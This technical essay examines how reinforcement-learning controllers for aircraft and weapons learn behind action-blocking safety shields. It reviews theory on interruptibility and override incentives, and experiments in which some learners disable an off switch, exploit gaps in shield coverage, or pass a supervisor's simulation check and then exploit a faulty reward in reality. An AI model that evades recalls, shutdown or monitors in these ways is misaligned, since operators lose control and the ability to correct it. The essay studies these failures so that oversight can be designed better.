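# How training behind an action-blocking shield shapes what a weapon's control policy learns

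## Shields, aborts and policies trained by trial and error

A runtime shield sits between a learned controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes those it classes as safe, and blocks or replaces the rest. Engineers also call it a safety filter or, in aerospace, run time assurance (RTA). Shields are appealing for autonomous aircraft and weapons because engineers can specify what a small, separate checker must prevent and verify that it does so, whereas they have no guarantee of what a large neural network will do next.

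A learned controller adapts to its training environment. If a shield is present during training, some of the controller's mistakes never have their usual consequences. The controller might learn to keep well clear of situations in which the shield intervenes, but it might also learn to rely on the shield or drift towards situations that the shield's checks do not cover. Which of these happens matters a good deal on a weapon, where an intervention can mean calling off an attack.

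### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent interacts with an environment in a series of time steps. The *state* is the situation at a given step, the *action* is what the agent does in response, and the *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the rewards.

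*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes simulated air combat in which each policy receives information about its own aircraft and the nearest enemy. The policy's actions are settings for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, plus a command to fire the cannon. One policy is trained to place the aircraft behind the enemy and pointing at it, and another to destroy the enemy.

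Training does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A two-step detour therefore lowers the discounted reward by about 0.02. Whether a trained policy goes around a forbidden area or moves along its edge depends on trade-offs of this size.

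An abort is an override that ends or suspends the mission. It cuts off all the reward that the policy would have collected afterwards, so it acts as a penalty even if the designers never wrote one into the reward. But if most steps carry a negative reward, ending early raises the return. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a simulated pendulum whose episode ended as soon as it tipped past its limit. They added a constant 5 to every step's reward because the agent might otherwise have learned to end the episode as fast as possible.

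A program that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions too, because it has no other way to find out that a manoeuvre is fatal. Simulators make this tolerable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew in dogfights aboard a modified F-16 taught itself this way rather than learning from pilots' engagement reports.

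An *on-policy* algorithm must learn from actions its own current policy selected, while an *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations. In Murphy's classification, proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, and Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) are off-policy. When a shield overrides the policy, it substitutes an action the policy did not select, so the two kinds of algorithm can respond differently to a shield. Hamilton and colleagues ran their experiments with both PPO and SAC for this reason.

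### One time step behind a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone moves between the cells of a grid, among buildings, in a wind that can push it off course. The policy receives the drone's position and proposes a move, say north. The shield has a simplified model of the world and a specification of what must not happen, here hitting a building. It uses the model to work out where the move could lead. If the move meets the specification, the proposed action becomes the executed action and the drone flies north. If not, the shield substitutes another move. This substitution is an override. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation.

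The check has to look beyond the next cell. In the strictest version, the designers assume that the wind always blows in the worst direction. A cell is dangerous if, for every move open to the drone there, the wind could carry it into a wall. The computation marks those cells, then the cells from which the wind could force the drone into a marked one, and works backwards until it finds no more. From any unmarked cell, the drone always has a move that keeps it among the unmarked cells. A shield built on this calculation blocks moves that could take the drone into a marked cell, so it may intervene several moves before a policy in training would have caused a collision.

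A shield based on worst-case reasoning can block almost every action, so some shields use probabilities instead. A probabilistic shield classes an action as safe if the drone could still keep its risk of disaster over the next *h* steps at or below a threshold ε after taking it. The designers choose *h* and ε.

During training, the learning algorithm also stores each step as experience. After an override, it can store either the action the policy proposed or the action the machine executed. If it stores the proposed action, it pairs it with the reward that the replacement earned, and it may subtract an override penalty each time the shield overrides the policy. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose, because an override otherwise breaks the link between an action and its reward.

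### Menus, fallback controllers and smallest corrections

Some shields act before the policy chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, calls this preemptive shielding. At each step, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, implements the list as a mask, a row of yes-or-no values covering every action, and applies it at every step of training. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study masks that remove illegal moves in strategy games. Preemptive shielding suits policies that have a small set of actions to choose from. Because the learner can choose only allowed actions, the shield never has to override it, and the training record contains no failed attempts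 at forbidden actions.

Other shields act after the policy has chosen an action, which the 2017 paper calls post-posed shielding. Aerospace engineers mostly use this kind of shield, and Hamilton and colleagues describe two designs for it.

A *simplex* shield switches between two controllers. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is inside the safe set, the shield lets the action through unchanged. If not, a fallback controller takes over, which is simple and trusted but usually does the job less well. An abort fits this pattern because the learned policy loses control and a simpler controller levels the wings or flies the aircraft home.

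An *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that restores safety. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖executed action − proposed action‖, subject to the barrier constraints

The barrier constraints are conditions that stop the safety margin from shrinking once the system reaches the edge of the safe set. If a policy commands a hard turn towards a no-fly line, a simplex shield would leave the turn alone until the last safe moment and then hand the aircraft to the fallback. An ASIF would ease the turn just enough to keep the aircraft on the permitted side. During training, a policy behind a simplex shield therefore loses control abruptly, while one behind an ASIF can keep pushing towards the limit and move along it.

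### How the shield knows where safety ends

A system can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. A car one metre from a wall at high speed has broken no rule yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Shields therefore keep the system in a smaller set of states, from which some action can always keep it within the limits.

With an *explicit* safe set, engineers work out that boundary in advance and write it down as inequalities. In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft docking simulation, for example, approach speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance, so the limit at 100 metres is about 0.4 metres per second. Checking the inequalities takes almost no computing time, but finding good ones is hard, and cautious ones rule out many safe states.

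With an *implicit* safe set, the shield uses simulation instead of a formula to check whether the fallback controller could still rescue the system. In the pendulum test, the limit was a tilt of one radian, about 57 degrees. The shield first simulated the proposed action for one step and intervened if the result broke the limit. Otherwise it simulated up to 100 further steps with the fallback in charge and intervened if any of them broke the limit. This method takes more computing time, but engineers don't have to derive the boundary. The boundary also depends on the fallback. A less capable fallback can rescue the system from fewer states, so the shield intervenes earlier and more often. Both kinds of safe set work with both simplex shields and ASIFs, which gives Hamilton and colleagues four designs to compare.

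### Three regimes of training and use

In *shielded training with the shield kept*, the shield filters the policy's actions during training and stays in place once the policy is in use. Most advocates of shielding have this arrangement in mind.

In *shielded training with the shield later lost or removed*, the policy learns behind a shield and then acts without one. Engineers may remove the shield on purpose, having used it only as a training aid, or a sensor failure may disable it. Researchers also remove the shield to study this situation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, reports running shield-trained snake-game policies for 1,000 games with the shield off.

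In *deployment-only shielding*, the policy learns without a shield and engineers add one after training. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a policy that learned to hold a simulated F-16 at its commanded airspeed and a shield that filters the policy's throttle actions at run time.

Könighofer and colleagues note that when a shield's corrections follow fixed rules, the shield and the environment together form a single ordinary decision problem. The shield is then part of the world the policy learns in. If the shield is kept after training, the policy operates in that same world. Removing it changes the world, because actions that had no effect during training now have one. Adding a shield only after training has the opposite effect, because in some situations it blocks actions that worked during training.

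### What a weapon's shield might enforce

The word "shield" covers three different jobs on a weapon, and evidence about one may say little about another.

Flight safety is the most familiar use of a shield. Shield AI (2025), an American defence company, describes a runtime assurance layer that sits between its autonomy software and an aircraft's flight controls and intervenes before a collision with the ground or another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Heiner, Busse and colleagues, 2022) examines which safety constraints such a layer should enforce for a learned tactical autopilot. The layer relies mostly on physical facts: position, speed, terrain and what the airframe can do.

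*Limits on place or target* restrict where a weapon may go and what it may strike. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a filter that enforces such a limit on simulated pursuers. It keeps each pursuer a minimum distance from its target unless a planner has assigned that pursuer to "neutralize", in which case the filter lifts the limit and permits a direct hit. Enforcing a boundary on a map requires only good navigation, but enforcing a limit on targets also requires recognising the target correctly. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

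A *human recall order* differs from both because its trigger is a message, which may not correspond to anything in the vehicle's surroundings. The closest published work covers permissions that people give beforehand. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) discusses rules that name the classes of action needing prior authorization, with a checker that blocks violations before they take effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a learned system ranks incoming drones and a human operator approves or changes the ranking. A recall instead withdraws permission after the action has begun. To train a policy behind a recall shield, someone has to decide how often simulated orders arrive, when in the attack they arrive, and whether anything in the policy's observations gives warning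 of them. If the simulation contains no recall orders, the policy cannot learn about them.

### Avoidance, gaps and failure

Three questions follow about any policy trained behind a shield, and each needs its own measurement.

Overrides should become less frequent as training proceeds, but this doesn't by itself show that the policy has learned to avoid situations that trigger an abort. The number also falls if the policy reaches the boundary as often as before but proposes better actions there. An experimenter therefore needs to log both the states the policy visits and the actions it proposes. If the shield instead gives the policy a menu of permitted actions, there are no overrides to count, so the only test is to remove the menu and see what the policy picks.

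In the drone experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone trained without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a fairly high risk of hitting a building. With shield thresholds of 3 and 5 percent, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little more distance. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around them and earned less reward. The safer routes alone do not show whether the policy learned caution, because the shield blocked the risky moves and the policy might still choose them if they were available.

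Avoidance is also not always welcome. Designers want a policy to keep clear of no-strike areas, but a policy that keeps clear of the circumstances in which an operator tends to order a recall could be evading oversight. A simple count of aborts would show the same improvement in both cases.

*Does the policy exploit coverage gaps?* A coverage gap is a situation in which the shield allows an action that its designers meant it to block. Because the shield does not flag these actions, an experimenter needs an independent measure of harm to detect exploitation. Good evidence would be a policy that enters a known gap increasingly often during training, and more often than a comparable policy trained behind a shield without the gap. Gaps most often arise because the shield's model of the world leaves out something relevant.

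A gap can also appear when the model is exactly right. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system whose risk of disaster may not exceed 10 percent over four steps, with a risky action that carries a 10 percent chance of disaster each time. Taking it once is acceptable. But the usual probabilistic shield checks only whether the system could stay within the limit from the current step on, and after each step without disaster, it still could. The shield therefore permits the risky action at every step. A policy that takes it all four times runs a risk of about 34 percent and is never overridden. If the risky action earns more reward, training will push the policy towards it.

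*How does the policy behave if the shield fails?* The basic test is to freeze a trained policy and run it twice, with the shield on and with it off. Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent on the shield if it needs the shield to behave safely and successfully. They look for a marked drop in return and success when the shield is removed, and they found one in some of their shield-trained policies but not in others. The test also needs a comparison with a policy trained and run without a shield, because any policy may do badly if the task is hard. Switching the shield off before the start is a milder test than a failure in mid-flight, which may leave the policy in a state close to the boundary that it could only have reached with the shield's help.

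A limited search of the public literature found no study that trained a weapon-engagement policy behind a shield and reported the result, though classified or unpublished work may exist. Besides the cannon-armed aircraft already described, *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) trains simulated F-16s to fight with short-range missiles, a gun and countermeasures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) gives its policy a table showing which weapons can reach which targets. The table resembles a menu of permitted actions, but it covers feasibility, not safety. The pursuit-evasion filter does enforce engagement limits, but the planner above it is a language model, not a policy that learned behind the filter. Any account of avoidance, gaps and failure in weapons therefore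 has to start from theory and from simulated robots, spacecraft and games.

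## Theory: which learning algorithms respond to being overridden

Two learning algorithms can train behind the same shield, for the same reward, and produce one policy that avoids overrides and another that keeps proposing the blocked action indefinitely. The result depends on the formula each algorithm uses to update its estimates. For small problems, where a program can keep a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, researchers have proved which formulas lead to which behavior.

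### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) presented the first results of this kind. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. The designers chose these rewards so that the robot would prefer fetching. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. These shutdowns lower the average reward for a trip outside to about 0.5, so a robot that learns from the rewards it actually receives will stay indoors.

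The two researchers wanted such interventions not to affect what an algorithm learns. They call a learning algorithm *safely interruptible* if its policy ends up choosing actions as though it would never be interrupted again, however often people interrupted it during training. Such a policy neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them out. "Safely" refers to the operator's control over the machine. The policy does not become more careful, so the warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and people still have to bring it back.

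They proved that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, lacks it but gains it with a small change to its update rule. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later addressed the same problem for several agents learning at the same time.

The proofs assume that during learning, an interruption sometimes fails to take effect even after the operator has pressed the button, and that its reliability can approach 100 percent only in the long run. Otherwise the algorithm might never find out where the interrupted action leads. A simulator can include a stop button that occasionally does nothing, but a flight-safety shield that blocks the same dive on every attempt violates this assumption, so the proofs do not cover it.

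### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work from interruptions to almost any kind of override. They start from the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process (MDP). To the states, actions, reward function R and discount factor γ, it adds the probabilities P_S of moving from one state to another after each action. It takes for granted that the machine executes whatever the policy π selects. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption and add one more component, the action-selection function:

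P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the policy is π

The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*. If P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s) everywhere, nothing interferes with the policy and the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. Langlois and Everitt call π, which generates the proposed actions, the *virtual policy*. They use *empirical policy* for the behaviour that results from P_A, meaning the actions that are executed.

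The common shield designs all fit this form. For a menu of permitted actions, P_A sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For a simplex shield, P_A leaves safe proposals unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the fallback controller's action. A human recall order can be modeled as a fixed probability that "abort" replaces the policy's proposed action.

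Because P_A depends on the policy as a whole, the model also covers supervisors that do more than check the current action. A supervisor could inspect the activations inside a neural network, or run the policy in a simulator before letting it act. The model even covers a damaged actuator that no longer carries out commands. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a recent paper on drones, draws on the model and discusses it alongside run time assurance and shielding.

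### Two incentives to avoid overrides

A learner that loses reward through overrides can recover some of it in two ways. It can steer towards states in which the shield or supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call this the *adversarial state incentive*. The learner can also shape the policy itself so that no override happens at the current step, which is the *adversarial policy incentive*. For example, the policy might propose an action that passes the check, or a network might develop internals that look reassuring to a supervisor who inspects them.

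Either incentive can lead to compliance or evasion, although both names suggest misconduct. An aircraft that stays well away from a no-strike area is responding to the state incentive, and so is one that flies where the shield's map has a gap. The policy incentive can produce a lawful proposal or an unlawful one that the check misses. The theory predicts whether a learner will respond to overrides and by which route, but whether that response is compliance or evasion depends on what the shield covers.

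Langlois and Everitt diagram the causal structure of a learning objective to find which incentives it creates. A learner has reason to respond to P_A only if P_A affects the reward along some path that bypasses the learner's choice of policy, and the policy can influence something on that path. The objective creates a policy incentive if the policy can influence the executed action directly, and a state incentive if it can influence the states on the path. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model in a more detailed causal notation and points out that ignoring the override mechanism is in general suboptimal for the agent, so when a trained policy does ignore overrides, the cause is usually a simplifying assumption in its learning rule.

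### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt show that the usual learning objectives, which all lead to the same best policies in an ordinary MDP, lead to different ones when P_A changes actions.

The most direct objective is *reward maximisation*, which means finding the policy with the highest expected return in the actual environment, overrides included. Evolution strategies do this by running many variants of a policy and shifting the search towards those that score best. Overrides lower the scores, so the search favours any variant that avoids them, by whatever means. This objective therefore creates both incentives. Evolution strategies also need many runs, because they use only the total score from each run and ignore what happened at each step.

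Q-learning pursues *Bellman optimality*. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the machine executes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The estimates have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states. The "max" assumes that the machine will get to execute the best available action in s′. P_A does not appear anywhere in the equation, so its solution is the same with a shield as without one. Q-learning behind a shield thus learns the policy that would be best if the shield did not exist, and it has neither incentive. This holds only if the algorithm files each reward under the action that the machine executed.

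Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. Behind a shield, "the next action" can mean two things, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions:

Virtual Sarsa: a′ is an action sampled from the policy, as proposed

Empirical Sarsa: a′ is the action that the machine executes

Virtual Sarsa optimizes for the *virtual policy value*. It estimates values as if every proposed action were carried out, so it learns to ignore the shield and has neither incentive. The modified Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong proved safely interruptible works the same way.

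Empirical Sarsa pursues the *empirical policy value*. Its value estimate for moving to state s′ includes the chance that the shield will intervene there, so it learns to avoid states where overrides reduce its return. But when it selects an action in the current state, it compares the values of executed actions as if whichever one it chose would be executed, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive. A policy trained this way may keep away from a guarded area, yet propose the forbidden action whenever it is inside one.

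The empirical objective can also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a three-action problem in which the third action is the most valuable as long as the policy chooses it with probability less than 1. Once the policy always chooses it, the override begins and the third action's value drops below the first's, so no policy satisfies the objective. They also prove that, under conditions on exploration, Empirical Sarsa finds a solution when one exists.

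These results also correct *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which explained an algorithm's response to overrides by whether it learns off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but of the three, only Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides. So knowing that PPO is on-policy and SAC is off-policy is not enough to predict what either will do behind a shield.

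### An example with three routes

Suppose a simulated aircraft can take any of three routes to a target. The direct route crosses a no-fly zone and earns a reward of 10 on arrival, but a shield aborts 40 percent of flights partway along it, and an aborted flight earns 0. A long route around the zone earns 8 and breaks no rule. The third route crosses the same zone at a point missing from the shield's map and earns 9. These numbers are invented, and the example omits discounting.

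A reward-maximising learner values the direct route at 0.6 × 10 = 6, the long route at 8 and the uncovered route at 9, so it takes the uncovered route. Its record then shows no overrides, although the aircraft breaks the rule on every flight.

Q-learning on executed actions values the direct route as if the shield never aborted a flight. At the point on that route where the abort may come, the machine executes "continue" in 60 percent of flights, and the algorithm credits that action with 10. In the other 40 percent it executes "abort", which the algorithm credits with 0. The algorithm values the route at the maximum of the two, which is 10, so the machine takes it every time and the shield keeps aborting 40 percent of flights.

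| Learner | Direct | Long | Uncovered | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 6 | 8 | 9 | Uncovered |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | 8 | 9 | Uncovered |
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa, storing executed actions | 10 | 8 | 9 | Direct |
| Q-learning, storing proposed actions | 6 | 8 | 9 | Uncovered |

The last row follows from a remark by Langlois and Everitt. If the algorithm records the action before the shield modifies it, it treats an override as an ordinary change of state that happened to turn out badly. "Continue" then earns 10 in 60 percent of flights and 0 in the rest, so its value falls to 6 and Q-learning does respond to the shield. Whether the algorithm ignores overrides or learns to avoid them can therefore depend on one line of the code that stores its experience.

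Now suppose that engineers close the gap, so that the uncovered route disappears, and that the shield aborts only 10 percent of direct flights. The direct route is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a reward-maximising learner, which prefers it to the lawful route at 8. An override penalty p reverses the preference if

9 − 0.1p < 8, which means p > 10

The penalty has to exceed the reward for reaching the target. If the abort rate fell to 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 190. Above 20 percent, the long route has the higher expected reward even without a penalty. When a shield seldom fires, the policy therefore learns to avoid overrides only if each one carries a very large penalty.

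Even a heavy penalty has no effect on the uncovered route, because the shield never fires there. It also has no effect on Q-learning that stores executed actions. The algorithm assigns the penalty to "abort", so "continue" still has the highest value and the direct route keeps its value of 10. To change what the policy proposes, designers have to apply the penalty to the proposed action.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

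Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions by training four algorithms to convergence: Q-learning, the two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES. In the first environment, *Simulation-Oversight*, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

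Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor aborted them every time they reached the real task. Given the payoffs, that policy averages −2.6 per episode, whereas honest work in reality averages 1.8. All three table-based learners had started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, but training led them to abandon it.

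Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where no supervisor intervenes, and exploited the flaw there for an average of 0.6. It had learned that choosing the real task would lead to an abort, but it hadn't learned to change the simulated behaviour that caused the abort, as expected from its lack of a policy incentive.

The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest return, about 2.7. This policy behaved as intended in the simulation, passed the supervisor's test, and then exploited the faulty reward in reality. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms to find it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their lower returns, because their repeated aborts make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

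This result depends on a supervisor who judges the real task by the policy's behaviour elsewhere. Most runtime shields check only the action proposed in the current state, so the policy has less opportunity for such a trick. The result would be more relevant to a weapon whose operators authorise an engagement after watching the policy in a simulator.

The other two environments come from Leike and colleagues and are small grids in which the agent walks to a goal. In *Off-Switch*, the shorter path runs through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption. In *Whisky-Gold*, a flask of whisky lies on the direct path to the gold. Drinking it gives a small bonus, but afterwards 90 percent of the agent's actions are random. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid and biased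 the random moves away from the goal to speed up training. They plot results from 15 training runs per algorithm in each environment, although their appendix gives the number as 10.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both environments. An operator's interruption and self-inflicted damage both enter the learning rule as changes to the executed action, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. The pattern was clear, but individual Virtual Sarsa runs in Off-Switch fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

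They also describe a way around the dilemma, in which designers decide separately for each kind of override whether the learner should treat it as a changed action or as an event in the world. On a weapon, the training code could store the proposed action after a no-strike override, so that the policy learns to keep away from such areas. After a recall order it could store the executed action, so that the policy gains no reason to avoid recalls. None of these experiments combined the two treatments in one learner. The method also requires overrides that depend only on the current state and the proposed action, which rules out the Simulation-Oversight supervisor.

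### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both Sarsas assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and they require the machine to execute every combination infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action prevents this. Langlois and Everitt note that the usual remedy, in which the policy occasionally proposes a random action, gives no guarantee because the shield blocks the random proposals too. If the table were updated only for executed actions, the entry for a permanently blocked action would keep its starting value. The policy would keep proposing the action if the programmer had set that value high, and would stop if the value was low.

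Unlike a table, a neural network has no separate entry for each action in each state. It estimates the value of a blocked action from similar actions and states, and the estimate can be badly wrong. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports a failure that may have this cause. In its simulated task, a safe controller pulled a cart towards one position while the learner had to bring it to another, up to 0.2 metres away. Under frequent hard interventions, learning stagnated and performance fell sharply, which the proofs for tables do not predict. The paper attributes this to persistent overrides, which it says led to extrapolation errors in the *critic*, the network that estimates returns.

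Refinements added in deep learning systems can also change how an algorithm responds. Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a deep descendant of Q-learning that normally adds up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. They cut this to a single step because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Rewards summed over several steps depend on the actions executed in between, so overrides affect the values the agent learns. A system that its makers describe as a form of Q-learning may therefore respond to a shield even though, by the theorem for plain Q-learning, it should not.

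The theory is least developed for policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. They adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, on one artificial problem in which the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this and averaged 0.55, Q-learning averaged −0.46, and REINFORCE did worst at −0.54. They report that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed and leave the explanation to future work.

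None of these proofs covers PPO or SAC, which engineers use in practice for shielded training. We have to use their update rules and work on related algorithms to infer how they respond to being overridden.

PPO probably responds to overrides when, as is usual, the shield runs inside the simulator and the algorithm records its own proposals. The return after an override then counts for or against the proposal that triggered it. If the shield checks only the current state and proposal, the basic policy gradient points towards higher return with the shield in place, as reward maximisation would. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. But PPO improves its policy in small local steps, so it could miss a route the shield does not cover that a full search would find.

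Some support comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), which compares two ways of training behind a shield that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The first treats the shield as part of the environment, and the second treats it as part of the policy. For A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO that estimates the value of states, the paper proves that the two produce identical updates at every step. The analysis leaves out PPO and SAC because their modifications would need lengthy derivations of their own.

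SAC is harder to classify because its response to the shield depends on which actions are stored. Its critic estimates the value of state-action pairs using a next action sampled from the current policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. If the stored experience contains executed actions, SAC should tend to ignore the shield, because the critic's estimates are computed as if the next proposed action will be executed. If the experience contains proposed actions, SAC can learn from any loss of reward an override causes, but a second problem arises.

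Many unsafe proposals lead to the same replacement action, and so to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. An accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value, so its values don't push the policy from a wildly unsafe proposal toward a mildly unsafe one, or toward one on the edge of the safe set. A common remedy is an override penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which gives worse proposals lower values.

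Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, argue that aliasing can lead algorithms such as SAC to overvalue unsafe proposals, because the shield hides the consequences of executing them. In their simulations of robots sharing a space, robots trained with SAC behind a shield collided in 98 percent of episodes after the shield was removed. They trained their own policies only on executed actions and never used the critic to value an action missing from the data. This was not enough, because the shield had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the data contained almost no examples of how to escape one. They had to generate near-collisions artificially and train the policy to imitate the shield's corrections there.

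## Theory: what the best policy behind a shield learns and leaves unlearned

An algorithm's update rule determines how it responds to overrides during training, but theory can also describe the policy that completely successful training would produce. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy behind a perfect shield earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety limits, as long as the shield stays on. The proof covers only the actions that are executed. It doesn't establish which actions the policy proposes, and these matter if the shield fails because nothing then blocks the unsafe ones.

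### The perfect-shield theorem

Oh and colleagues add a *failure set*, the states the system must never enter, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The best safe policy is the one with the highest expected return among all policies whose probability of ever entering the failure set is zero. This is stricter than the usual approach in constrained reinforcement learning, which limits failures only on average and so tolerates an occasional one.

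They write Ω* for the largest possible safe set. In a state inside Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also inside Ω*. A perfect shield is then a fixed rule φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a, returns the executed action, and meets two conditions:

φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the proposal a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a shield that slightly adjusts a command and one that brakes hard can both be perfect.

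The *filtered environment* is the world with the shield built into it. The policy proposes an action a, but the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues prove three claims about this environment.

No policy that arises during training takes the system out of the safe set, because training starts inside Ω* and every executed action leads to another state inside it.

An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision problems also converges in the filtered environment, as long as it meets its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration. The shield never changes, so the filtered environment is itself an ordinary decision problem with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* had already made a similar argument for shields with internal memory, if the learner can observe the shield's state.

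*Optimality.* The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same shield, is also the best safe policy in the original world. The proof compares two equations for the value V(s) of a state:

Filtered environment: V(s) = max over all a of { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Original world, safe actions only: V(s) = max over safe a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

The shield leaves safe proposals unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe actions, so the values of φ(s, a) over all proposals a are exactly the safe actions in state s. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of executed actions. Discounting ensures that each equation has only one solution, so the two solutions are equal. Similarly, a policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment comes within ε of the best safe return.

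The theorem shows that training behind a perfect shield does not limit how good a policy can become, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. Oh and colleagues measured returns in simulation that are consistent with this result. They recommend building the most permissive shield available, training any policy behind it and deploying the two together.

### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem holds only if a perfect shield exists. If every action carries some chance of disaster, however small, the safe set is empty. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances have no upper bound. A speed limit or a geographic boundary can meet the condition if engineers can bound the wind and the navigation error. A rule against striking the wrong kind of target is unlikely to meet it, because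 every recognition system makes some errors.

Even when a perfect shield exists, engineers may be unable to compute it. Oh and colleagues put the limit of exact computation at about six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated car had at least 40 observation dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate the shield. One of their two designs still gave a strict guarantee, because it checked that the car could always come to a stop, and a stopped car is safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers would have to find another state that is safe indefinitely.

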